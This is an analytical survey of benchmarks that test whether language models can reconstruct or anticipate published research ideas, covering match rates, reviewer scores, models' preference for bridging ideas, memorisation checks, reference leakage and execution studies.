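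The reviewers read a title, an abstract and the five-slot summary. The table gives their average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Documents | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a match | 50.0 | 60.4 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Papers without a match | 49.7 | 64.6 | 54.5 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
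| Proposals with a match | 40.6 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals without a match | 36.5 | 57.6 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

The unmatched proposals had the lowest score in every column. If most of them were good ideas that people had missed, they should have scored much closer to the papers. But they were only slightly worse than the matched proposals, with a difference of 1.3 points overall and 7.6 points in expected success. Suppose that individual ratings of expected success have a standard deviation of 25 points, or one step on the reviewers' five-step scale. The difference between two groups of 96 reviews would then have a standard error of

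*25 × √(2/96) ≈ 3.6 points*

The 7.6-point difference is about twice that, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because two reviews of the same document aren't independent. The difference is reasonable but not strong evidence that unmatched proposals are less likely to work.

The larger gap between proposals and papers is also hard to interpret. A published abstract usually reports that the method worked, which makes success easy to predict. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so any prejudice against AI would have lowered the proposals' scores.

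Averages can also hide a few excellent unmatched proposals. One reviewer gave 75 overall to an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 and guessed that it was a human paper. The proposal added a topic model to a world model so that recurring behaviours would stand out. An unmatched 2026 paper about sabotage by AI research agents got only 25 from one of its reviewers.

The idea matching scores below are for each model in the frontier set-up, averaged over the four areas.

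| Source | Idea matching | Reviewers' overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

The models' order by idea matching is almost the reverse of their order by rating, so a higher idea matching score doesn't mean that a model writes better proposals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the fewest ideas, yet its proposals scored almost as high overall as the published papers and higher on soundness, presentation and contribution. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, so small differences mean little, but the 24-point gap between Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too large to dismiss. Perhaps weaker models describe problems in general terms, which makes it easier for a judge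 to find agreement, while a detailed proposal has more ways to differ from a paper.

### The kinds of ideas that models prefer

A model could fail to reproduce any published idea and still propose a similar mix of research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 11,683 papers: 5,994 from the main machine learning conferences and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model picked about six earlier works that seemed to have shaped the paper's idea. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of these works and wrote a new idea, with a motivation and a method.

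This way of choosing earlier works seems to add few irrelevant ones. When Chen and colleagues later used a similar process for *IdeaAnchor*, the papers' authors called only 3 of 134 works unimportant.

GPT-5.4-mini classified every idea, human or generated, on two axes. The first, the *opportunity pattern*, is why the study is needed. The seven options are a contradiction, a missing explanation, too narrow a scope, missing evidence, separate lines of work that need connecting, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources such as data or computing power. The second, the *method paradigm*, is how the study contributes. A study can combine existing work, extend its scope, make it more robust, derive something formally, measure something, build a system, or search for a better solution.

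Two authors checked GPT-5.4-mini's labels for 150 papers, and the average kappa was 0.84 for the first axis and 0.81 for the second. They judged whether the labels were acceptable rather than choosing their own, which probably made agreement more likely.

The models strongly preferred *bridging* on the first axis and *synthesis* on the second. Bridging means that the gap lies between separate lines of work, and synthesis means that combining them is the central contribution. A method doesn't count as synthesis just because it has several components.

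| Papers | Bridging, human | Bridging, nine models | Synthesis, human | Synthesis, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

The gap is largest in machine learning. Chen and colleagues measure the overall difference between a model's mix of ideas and the human mix with the total variation distance:

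*distance = ½ × Σ |model's share − human share|*

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models closest to people, the distance on the first axis is 0.447 for machine learning papers. Bridging ideas make up 58.7% of its ideas but 14.0% of the published ones, and this excess of 44.7 percentage points accounts for the whole distance. The same is true of seven of the other eight models, to within rounding. Bridges are therefore the only kind of idea these models propose too often, which leaves too few of almost everything else.

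This could explain some of the failures in the reconstruction tests. In at least 44.7% of the machine learning cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed bridging separate lines of work when the real paper had a different kind of motivation, so it probably missed the target idea. This tendency would matter less in GIANTS, where every target idea combines two parent papers.

### Whether the prompt causes the bridging

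Anyone given six papers and asked for one new idea might reasonably look for a way to connect them. The original prompt encouraged this by describing the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas" and telling it to synthesise the research gap in its motivation. The researchers who wrote the real papers had no such instruction.

Chen and colleagues tried a more neutral prompt with two of the models, replacing "synthesizing" with "generating" and "synthesize" with "describe". Bridging fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the wording isn't the main cause. But they still gave the models the same papers and asked for a single idea based only on them, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the task itself.

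Two other changes strengthened the preference. On a sample of 1,000 papers, Chen and colleagues replaced the abstracts with summaries the models had written from the full texts. Bridging ideas rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised bridging on the full set to 71.1% and 59.1%, respectively. These results rule out too little information or too little reasoning as the cause of the preference. They help less in deciding whether it is a general habit or an effect of the task, because a model that interprets the task as "connect these papers" would also connect them more thoroughly with more information and longer reasoning.

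Chen and colleagues also had a language model reduce each idea to one sentence without its technical details, and then compared the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the two models' ideas but only 2.35% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb in 9.13% of human ideas and 0.92% of the models', and "decouple" in 2.33% of human ideas and 0.21% of the models'. People more often changed one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated together.

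For the same set of papers, the two models' ideas were also more similar to each other (cosine similarity 0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 for Qwen3-8B and 0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The models could have learned the same habit, or could be responding in the same sensible way to the same request. GPT-5 also produced similar papers from varied references in the simulated literature that Ajith and colleagues built, but it was also given a set of papers to build on.

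One result seems to count against the objection. If the models were simply trying to use everything they had received, their ideas should be about equally similar to all of the earlier works. The human ideas scored 0.72 on an entropy measure that is higher when the similarities are more even, and the models' ideas scored 0.65 and 0.67. So the models wrote more about integration but drew on fewer of the papers. This comparison favored the human ideas, though, because a language model had chosen the earlier works to fit them.

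The mechanism analyses therefore describe the habit well but don't settle its cause, since the models wrote the ideas under the same kind of task. The agents tested by Zhong and colleagues, which chose their own reading, provide some outside evidence. They also had narrow preferences, but different ones. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was free to work on anything in automated research, building benchmarks made up 27% of its method labels, compared with 7% for the human papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time in every area and set-up. Giving a model several papers is evidently not the only cause of a narrow range of ideas, but it might explain the specific preference for bridging.

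The way the human ideas were obtained could also widen the gap. A language model extracted them from finished papers, following instructions to describe how each paper departed from earlier work. This may have favoured descriptions of a specific change over descriptions of a combination. The papers had also been through months of experiments and peer review, whereas the models' ideas were first drafts. A project that begins as "combine these two methods" may end as "replace this component" once the authors learn which part made the difference.

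A fairer comparison would give researchers the same six abstracts and the same instructions, then classify their first ideas. If they also proposed bridges half the time, most of the gap would come from the task.

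## Memory of the target and hints in the input

A model can match a target idea without working it out, because it may have seen the target paper in training or the test input may reveal much of the idea. The available checks suggest that memory adds little to most scores, although every check has gaps. Hints in the input seem to matter more, and one experiment measures their effect on the same targets.

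### Which papers a model could have seen

A model whose knowledge cutoff is before a conference may still have seen a paper presented there, because the paper may already have been public. Of the 120 ICML 2026 papers that Chen and colleagues used as targets, 35 were public before 2026 began, two of them since 2024. Another 23 appeared in the first sixteen days of February 2026, probably because many authors post a preprint soon after submitting to the conference. A model with a knowledge cutoff of January 31 could therefore have seen 44 of the papers, and one with a cutoff of February 16 could have seen 67.

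A benchmark also becomes less reliable as new models arrive, because their training data may include the target papers. All but two of the ICML papers came out after Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff, but 85 of them probably came out before Kimi K3's, so most of the targets may be in Kimi K3's training data. Testers can replace old targets with new ones, and the software behind PreScience needs only a new range of dates and a list of arXiv categories to do this. But the new papers may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's.

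Chen and colleagues also estimated the cutoffs of four of their seven models, by subtracting 116 days from the release date. That was the gap between cutoff and release for Claude, the shortest among the models they tested from Claude, GPT (143 days) and Gemini (384 days). Using the shortest gap is cautious because it gives a later cutoff, so more papers count as possibly seen. It puts Kimi K3's cutoff at March 22, 2026, whereas Gemini's gap would put it in June 2025. But if Kimi K3's developers released it less than 116 days after its cutoff, some papers that count as unseen were in its training data.

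### Checks for memory

Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check for memory in *AGENTIDEABENCH* by asking models to recite parts of the target papers. Their benchmark rates the quality of ideas in five disciplines rather than their closeness to a target, but they needed to rule out memory for similar reasons. The table compares their check with those of four other teams.

| Team | Check | Result |
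|---|---|---|
| Ajith and colleagues | Compare LACER scores for the month before and the month after each model's cutoff | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 4.90 before, 5.06 after; Claude Opus 4.5: 5.05 and 5.01; GPT-5.2: 5.71 and 5.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | Split the targets into 407 papers public by March 22, 2026 and 236 later ones | Across six fields, single models' match rates are 2.0 to 3.6 points lower on later papers; no consistent drop in machine learning |
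| Mo and colleagues | Ask 21 models for each target's background and reference list | ROUGE-L of 0.014 for backgrounds, with 91% reporting the paper as unknown; 0.060 and 79% for reference lists |
| Zhong and colleagues | Compare two models trained before 2026 with four newer ones that may have seen the 2026 papers | The older models reach about 26% of the human level on ideas, the newer ones 14% |
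| Wen and colleagues | Drop any paper that a generator recalls from its title | 87 test papers, with no significant link between a paper's date and its compression cost |

The comparison by Ajith and colleagues could easily fail to detect memory of the target papers. Of the papers published before a model's cutoff, those from the last month are the least likely to be memorised, because few people have had time to cite, summarise or copy them. The team also scored only roughly 5,000 papers per model, or about 400 a month, so each monthly average has a margin of error of around 0.2, and none of the three changes is larger than that.

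GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 scored almost the same, even though GPT-5.2's training cutoff comes after eleven of the twelve test months and GPT-5's comes before all of them. This suggests that memory of the target papers did not help much, unless GPT-5.2 is worse at the task for some other reason.

The split by Chen and colleagues covers a longer period. Its machine learning results are below, with estimated cutoffs marked by an asterisk.

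| Model | Cutoff | ML targets public by cutoff (of 120) | Match rate, 85 papers public by March 22, 2026 | Match rate, 35 later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jan 31, 2025 | 2 | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Dec 29, 2025* | 35 | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Jan 25, 2026* | 40 | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jan 31, 2026 | 44 | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Feb 16, 2026 | 67 | 7.7% | 7.3% |
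| GLM-5.2 | Feb 20, 2026* | 69 | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Mar 22, 2026* | 85 | 8.8% | 6.0% |
| Pipeline of four models | – | – | 24.3% | 19.7% |

Five of the seven models did better on the later papers, whereas memory of the targets would make them do worse. Kimi K3, which could have seen the most targets, did do worse. But the samples are small, so its drop of 2.8 points and the pipeline's drop of 4.6 could both be chance. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference between earlier and later papers has a standard error of a little over 2 points for a single model and about 6 for the pipeline. The pipeline's advantage over the best single model shrinks from 2.4 times on the earlier papers to 1.7 times on the later ones, partly because GLM-5.2 did unusually well on the later papers.

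In the other fields, most models did worse on later papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a useful control. None of the chemistry papers was public by its cutoff, but its match rate in chemistry still fell from 13.6% to 7.7%, the second-largest drop of the seven models, so the later chemistry papers were probably just harder. Physics is less clear. Gemini's rate fell by only 0.7 points, while the other six models' rates fell by 3.4 on average, so memory may have helped those six a little.

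Even if a paper was in the training data, the model may not have stored it. Chen and colleagues cite research predicting that, when a model has trained on far more text than it can hold, testers can hardly tell whether the training data included an average document. But people summarise, cite and post about a paper chosen for a talk at ICML more than they do an average document, so its idea may appear in the training data many times.

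The average ROUGE-L of 0.014 in the recitation test by Mo and colleagues adds little to the models' own reports that they didn't know the papers. A wrong attempt would score far higher, because papers in a field share so many words. In PreScience, a random paper from the same category scores about 0.12 against a real abstract. Most models must therefore have given no real answer. If 9% of answers scored 0.12 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.011.

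Another weakness of the test is that it measures recall of a paper's background and reference list. A model could remember the paper's idea without being able to recite either. The oldest model, Mistral 7B, had the highest overlap on reference lists, up to 0.17, even though it made its lists up. Across the 21 models, those that reproduced more of the targets scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.32), but with so few models this could be chance.

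Screening by title can miss papers that a generator remembers. A generator that can't describe a paper from its title might still recall the idea when given a better cue, and Wen and colleagues give their generators hints containing dozens of bits of information. Their check on dates would reveal memory only if the papers included some from before a model's training cutoff and some from after it.

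The result from Zhong and colleagues is the least informative about memory because it compares different models. One of the two older models, Llama 4 Scout, may have a high matching score because its proposals are vague. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched slightly fewer ideas in the frontier set-up than the best newer model. A more informative test would compare a single newer model's matches on papers from before and after its own cutoff.

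GIANTS has the targets most likely to have been in the models' training data. Its test papers start in July 2023, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-4B all came out in 2025. Memory could have helped the Gemini models, which would make GIANTS-4B's lead over them more impressive. But GIANTS-4B started from Qwen3-4B, which may also have been trained on many of the targets. Rewarding answers that resemble published ideas could have taught GIANTS-4B to use what it had memorized. He-Yueya and colleagues could test this by reporting the gain from training separately for papers published after Qwen3-4B's cutoff.

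### What the choice of references gives away

Anyone who chooses references after reading the target paper passes on information about it. A supplied topic can state part of the idea outright, as "conversational" does in the topic for the music recommender. The choice of parent papers is a less obvious hint. A paper in PreScience cites about 35 works, which form 595 possible pairs. If every pair is equally likely, naming the right one gives a reader who already has the whole list log₂ 595, or about 9, bits of information. GIANTS defines the target idea as something that combining the two papers makes possible, which also reveals to the model that a worthwhile combination exists.

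An unusual combination of references can reveal a paper's idea. The paper on unanswerable questions cited both *SQuAD*, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and *The Geometry of Truth*, which studies linear structure inside models. Few projects need both, and one of them is looking for a linear direction that marks unanswerable questions. Ajith and colleagues found that papers were easier to predict when their influential references covered more diverse topics, and suggest that there are fewer sensible ways to combine such references. Papers were also easier to predict when their influential references had fewer citations, perhaps because a little-known method has fewer uses than a famous one.

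The same team kept 984 target papers fixed and compared three sets of references: the usual influential references, all references, and "impact-revealing" references, which a language model selects. They also drew random samples from the larger sets to separate the effect of choosing references from the effect of giving more of them.

| Reference set | Average number | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
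|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all references | 3 | 4.74 | 4.68 | 4.14 |
| Random sample of impact-revealing references | 3 | 5.11 | 5.08 | 3.49 |
| Influential references | 3 | 5.62 | 5.50 | 4.78 |
| Random sample of all references | 10 | 6.19 | 6.00 | – |
| Impact-revealing references | 10 | 6.45 | 6.35 | 5.46 |
| All references | 35 | 6.89 | 6.63 | 6.22 |

GPT-5 scores 0.88 points higher when given the three most influential references instead of three random ones, and another 1.27 points higher when given the whole bibliography. Memory can't explain these gains, because all the target papers appeared after GPT-5's training cutoff. The whole bibliography is therefore a bigger hint than a few well-chosen references, even though the model has to work out which ones matter.

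Giving GPT-5 more papers helps much less when the target paper's authors didn't choose them. In the earlier experiment, adding up to ten related papers to the influential references didn't raise its score. Here, GPT-5 scored 0.57 points higher with ten references drawn at random from the target's whole bibliography than with the influential references alone. The two experiments used different samples of papers, but GPT-5's score with only the influential references was almost the same in both. Much of the benefit of a bibliography seems to come from what the authors' choices reveal about their project.

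The extra references may reveal the project's setting more than its central idea. Ajith and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 240 low-scoring predictions by type of failure, and the main ones were choosing the wrong domain and drifting towards a different application. Citations to datasets and competing methods would help correct both. A model could therefore gain a point on LACER by applying its idea to the right kind of data, though a strict judge might still reject the idea.

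Using bibliographies carries two further risks. First, a list of references is almost unique to its paper, so a model that saw the paper in training might recognise it from the list. Chen and colleagues replace the references' identifiers with anonymous labels but keep the titles and abstracts. They could test for recognition by giving a model the list and asking for the title of the paper it came from. Second, if the date used to filter the references is later than the target's first preprint, work that already builds on the target could stay in the list.

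The designs can be put in a rough order, from the most revealing to the least:

1. **Part of the idea.** SciMON's seed terms and many of the topics in AI Idea Bench 2025 belong to the contribution itself.
2. **The problem without the method.** FrontierScience Bench gives the authors' account of what needs solving, which often hints at the solution.
3. **Two parent papers.** They reveal little about the rest of the target paper, but GIANTS only asks for an idea that joins them.
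4. **The whole bibliography.** It shows the field, the likely datasets and many of the techniques.
5. **A few influential references.** They show what the paper builds on but leave its setting open.
6. **A field's earlier literature.** IdeaTaste's agents know the research area and sometimes a broad topic.
7. **No references.** Priced Guidance starts with only the general field of deep learning and charges for everything else.

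The relative order of bibliographies and influential references is based on the experiment above. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* supports ranking problems above a few references, because its untrained models scored higher when given only the research question than when given only the references. The other positions are a judgement, and a vague problem description could easily reveal less than an unusual bibliography.

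### Which papers become targets

Most benchmarks favour prominent papers. Chen and colleagues use ICML talks, Qiu and colleagues use conference highlights, Wen and colleagues use daily favourites on Hugging Face, and GIANTS requires at least two citations. Citations are harder to use when the model must not have seen the paper, because they take time to accumulate, and by the time a paper has many, it may already be in the training data. Conference selections and daily rankings are available sooner, but they reflect the tastes of reviewers and Hugging Face users.

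Prominence could raise or lower scores. Reviewers might choose a paper for a talk because its idea was hard to foresee, or a paper might attract attention because it addresses a fashionable problem and many people were expecting something like it. In PreScience, scores hardly varied with the number of citations a paper later received. This suggests that choosing highly cited targets wouldn't change the results much, though choosing papers that reviewers selected for talks might.

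A model can also score differently on two benchmarks just because one has more NLP papers. Among the arXiv categories that Ajith and colleagues compared, NLP papers were the hardest to predict and statistical machine learning papers the easiest. GIANTS-4B also had its lowest computer science score on NLP papers. Similarly, the technical reports among the Hugging Face favourites probably increase the compressed sizes.

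Practical requirements also exclude some papers. PreScience requires at least one influential reference, which leaves out papers that don't rely heavily on any earlier work. These may include some of the most original papers, and their ideas would probably be harder for a model to reconstruct.

Reconstruction is missing 48 ICML talks. Chen and colleagues couldn't match 24 of them to a record in the databases they searched. Another 18 had fewer than three usable references, one had no usable date, and for five a model returned too few hypotheses. Across the other five fields, only one title failed to match after testing began. The missing machine learning papers may be the ones that had no early preprint. If so, the remaining papers are more likely than the full set of talks to be in a model's training data.

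## What a match or a miss says about research ability

If a model has never seen the target paper and its input reveals little about the paper's idea, a match means that the model worked out an idea that researchers thought worth publishing. But research also involves choosing a problem, finding the relevant work, picking one idea out of several and making it succeed, and a reconstruction test covers only part of this. A miss is even harder to interpret, because the published idea was not the only good one available.

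### What a miss can mean

Different papers can have the same two parents. When He-Yueya and colleagues found such papers while building GIANTS, they kept only the most cited one as a target. A model that proposed the idea of one of the discarded papers would lose marks, even though that idea had been published.

If the published idea counts as good, the match rate is a product of two things:

*match rate = share of proposals that are good × chance that a good proposal is the published one*

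Claude Opus 4.8 matched the target with 8.2% of its hypotheses when given a machine learning paper's bibliography. The match rate would be about 8% if every hypothesis was good and each bibliography supported about twelve equally likely good ideas. It would also be about 8% if only a fifth of the hypotheses were good and 41% of those were the published idea. The match rate can't distinguish these cases, although the model would be an excellent source of ideas in the first and a poor one in the second.

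Comparing two models is safer, because the number of good ideas that a bibliography supports is the same for both. But the chance of a match also depends on how a model writes, since broad or conventional proposals are more likely to resemble whatever comes out next. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a research community's literature up to a cutoff and propose up to five ideas, in 624 trials across 52 topics. The small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored lower. The team also assessed the forecasts without reference to the later papers and found that Qwen2.5's were broader. They couldn't determine how much of its lead came from this, so the lead is weak evidence that Qwen2.5 is better at anticipating research.

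### No human score to compare with

A match rate of 8% is easiest to interpret by comparing it with what a good researcher would get, but none of the main reconstruction benchmarks reports an attempt by people working from the same references. The best models would already be ahead of experts at this task if experts matched 5% of the time, but they would be missing something that people see in a bibliography if experts matched 40% of the time.

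The existing human results are for related tasks. People beat GPT-4o at picking a paper's method from four options, which is easier than reconstructing its idea from the references. Zhong and colleagues measured how often papers from the same year share ideas, but the researchers who wrote those papers had chosen their own reading and problems. We can't predict from either result how well an expert would do with somebody else's bibliography.

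It would be practical to have people attempt the same task. At an hour per paper, one attempt at each of the 120 machine learning papers in Reconstruction would take 120 hours, and three attempts at each would take 360. Finding people who don't know the answer would be harder, since a specialist may have read the paper or heard the talk. Testers could collect the guesses before the papers become public, or recruit researchers from a neighbouring topic and discard any paper they recognise.

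### What a match leaves out

He-Yueya and colleagues divide discovery into choosing the parent papers and working out what follows from them. GIANTS tests only the second step. The first may be just as hard, since the systems Ajith and colleagues tested could rarely predict which earlier papers a team would build on.

A match also doesn't show that the model can identify which of its ideas is the good one, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If a model proposes five ideas and one is the published idea, somebody still has to decide which to pursue.

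Choosing between ideas is a separate skill, and people may not be very good at it either. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether people and models could tell which of two ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On NLP pairs, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A specially trained version of GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers was right 64.4% of the time on those pairs and 77% on the full test set. Models without the training, including o3, did no better than chance, even with the same tool. A model that can produce ideas therefore may not be able to choose between them, though training can apparently help.

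### Supplied references and the model's own search

AgentIdeaBench (Mo et al., September 2026) tests what changes when models find their own reading. It covers 40 narrow research areas in computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine. In one condition, a model gets the name of the area and a set of references, and writes a hypothesis of 80 to 150 words. In the other, it gets only the name and can make up to ten calls to a literature search tool. Three language models rate the quality of each hypothesis, not its closeness to a target, from 1 to 10 on originality, impact, feasibility, clarity and specificity, with originality counting most.

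In the main comparison, the eight models that did best with supplied references scored within 0.39 points of one another in that condition, but their scores spread over 1.39 points when they searched for references themselves. Mo and colleagues conclude that supplied references hide differences between the strongest models.

The contrast depends a lot on which eight models one compares. Choosing the top scorers in one condition guarantees close scores in that condition. The table shows the ranges recalculated from the published scores of the 28 models in the main analysis.

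| Models compared | Range with supplied references | Range with own search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight best with supplied references | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| The same eight without Qwen3 30B | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Eight best with own search | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| All 28 | 1.53 | 3.13 |

Among the eight best searchers, the range of scores is fairly similar whether the references are supplied or the models have to search for them. Across all the models, search widens the spread of scores and changes the ranking. Gemma-4 31B came second with supplied references but tenth with search. The weakest quarter of the models lost 0.18 points on average when they had to search, while the strongest quarter gained 0.76. A benchmark that supplies the references could therefore mislead readers about which model would do best on its own.

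Search raised the hypotheses' ratings for feasibility by 1.21 points, clarity by 0.63, specificity by 0.58 and impact by 0.23. Originality fell by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Reading more seems to have made the hypotheses more practical without making them newer. But automatic ratings of originality are unreliable, and Mo and colleagues say their checks against human judgments support this rating least. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), similar ratings correlated with experts' scores at only 0.36 to 0.39. The ratings could therefore have missed a small gain in originality.

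Two other conditions help explain the gain. Models given only the name of the area, with no references and no search, did about as well as models given references (the difference was 0.09 points and not significant). Mo and colleagues also gave each model a fixed list of the papers its own search had found. This was hardly better than giving it the original references, so most of the gain came from searching and reading over several steps, or from something else that goes with using tools.

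In PreScience, by contrast, GPT-5 came much closer to the target idea when it had the whole bibliography. The two benchmarks differ in fields and scoring, and Mo and colleagues chose references for a research area instead of taking them from one paper. Still, the results fit the idea that a bibliography helps a model mainly by revealing what the paper's authors were doing. A model can get much closer to the published idea without getting better at proposing research.

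### Whether ideas close to later papers are better

Closeness would still be a useful measure if ideas that resemble later papers tended to be better. Some evidence suggests they do. Training GIANTS-4B on similarity to published ideas helped its insights do better with a judge trained on citations, and expert reviewers in IdeaTaste gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that no paper matched. But the models in IdeaTaste that matched the most ideas also tended to get the worst reviews.

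HindSight, the benchmark by Jiang, tries to measure quality directly through the later success of similar papers. The score for a paper is

*0.6 × normalised citations + 0.4 × (1 if it appeared at a leading conference, otherwise 0)*

and an idea gets the score of its highest-scoring match, or 0 if it has none. Citations are normalised so that the most cited paper in the collection gets 1. The 100 ideas that Llama 3.3 70B wrote after searching the literature averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the 100 it wrote from a topic name alone. An LLM judge rated the two groups almost the same overall, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. The judge thought the ideas written without search were more novel and would have more impact, but were less feasible.

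Most of the gap in HindSight scores comes from how many ideas matched any paper. Dividing each average score by its match rate (81% with search, 42% without) gives 0.37 and 0.28 for the ideas that matched. Ideas written with search were 1.9 times as likely to match a paper, but their best matches scored only 1.3 times as high. Even this smaller difference may arise because ideas written with search matched more papers (nine on average, compared with about three) and so had more chances to match a successful one.

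Citations also add very little to a typical score. The median for ideas written with search was 0.403, almost certainly 0.4 for a leading conference plus 0.003 for citations. HindSight therefore mostly measures whether an idea is similar to at least one paper from a leading conference. Such a similarity is a reasonable sign that the idea belongs to an active area of research, but a weak measure of its impact.

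The model's training data may also include the first six months of the later papers, which begin in June 2023, because its knowledge cutoff was December 2023. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the papers to begin after the cutoff. In one of the showcase examples, the model proposed adding an adapter to control an image generator, which matched the highly cited paper *IP-Adapter*. *IP-Adapter* appeared in August 2023, four months before the cutoff, so the model may have remembered the idea instead of anticipating it.

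### Carrying the ideas out

Doing the research is a more direct way to learn whether an idea is good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an NLP idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers weren't allowed to change the core method. They each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

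The table compares these ratings, out of 10, with the ratings that the same ideas had received as proposals in the earlier study.

| Quality | Human ideas, as proposals | Model ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
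| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The scores for the model's ideas fell by between one and two points on every quality, while the scores for the human ideas fell only on the overall rating. The difference between these drops was statistically significant for all four qualities. The human ideas finished with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the model's proposals, but not whether the human ideas were better. It also used a 2024 model, so it provides little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas.

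For both groups, an idea's rating as a proposal was mostly a poor guide to its rating after the work was done. This counts in favour of reconstruction tests, because the main alternative is to have people or models rate proposals, and those ratings seem to miss problems that appear only when someone carries out the idea. A published idea has already been carried out, so a model that fully matches one has proposed something that the paper's authors could turn into a finished project. A partial match doesn't show this, since the missing part may be what made the idea work.

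Nobody has yet tested whether an idea's closeness to later work predicts how the project turns out. Researchers could start with the 43 executed ideas, measure how closely each one resembles NLP papers published since, and check whether the closer ones got higher ratings after the experiments. The sample is small, but the results would be the first direct evidence on whether matching later work is a sign of quality.

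### A cheap test that favours expected ideas

The best practical argument for reconstruction is that it costs less than an execution study. For their execution study, Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and $50 for each of 181 reviews, which comes to roughly $123,000 before computing costs. The study produced results for 24 ideas from one model. Wen and colleagues capped spending at $80 per paper across the generator, guide and judge, so testing one model on all 87 papers costs at most about $7,000. Testers can repeat this test whenever a new model comes out, whereas an execution study takes months and the model may be out of date before the results appear.

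The target idea is already published, so nobody can adjust it to suit a particular answer, but the choice of judge and threshold still affects what counts as a match.

The main objection is that a test of agreement with the published record penalises originality. An idea that the field won't reach for ten years scores the same as nonsense, as does a sensible idea that several groups tried and dropped without publishing. Jiang calls this problem "conformity bias" and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research. He-Yueya and colleagues want future metrics to prioritise conceptual novelty over similarity. Chen and colleagues describe Reconstruction as a stress test of how well models understand the literature, and say that a system for generating new ideas should be judged by novelty, feasibility and real-world impact.

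The objection is weaker than it appears, because the target ideas were new. Many of the machine learning targets in Reconstruction are among the most highly rated papers at ICML, and a model that predicts the idea of one of them has gone beyond the paper's references. But an average score mostly reflects success on the papers that are easiest to predict, so results on hard papers should be better evidence of originality. In Priced Guidance, for example, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had almost the same median cost, but Fable 5.1 did much better on the harder papers.

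The objection is stronger when developers train models on the score, because a model that learns to propose what the field is about to publish may stop proposing anything else. The score does no such harm when developers use it only as a measurement alongside others.

### What a rising score would say about automated AI research

Models are quickly getting better at carrying out research tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The same month, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks were mostly in software and had answers that METR could check.

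The projects in the execution study took people 103 hours, nearly four times as long. If METR's trend continued, models would reach that length in about seven months. A research project is less tidy than a task with a checkable answer, so it could take much longer. But these results suggest that the supply of good ideas may soon limit automated research more than the ability to carry them out.

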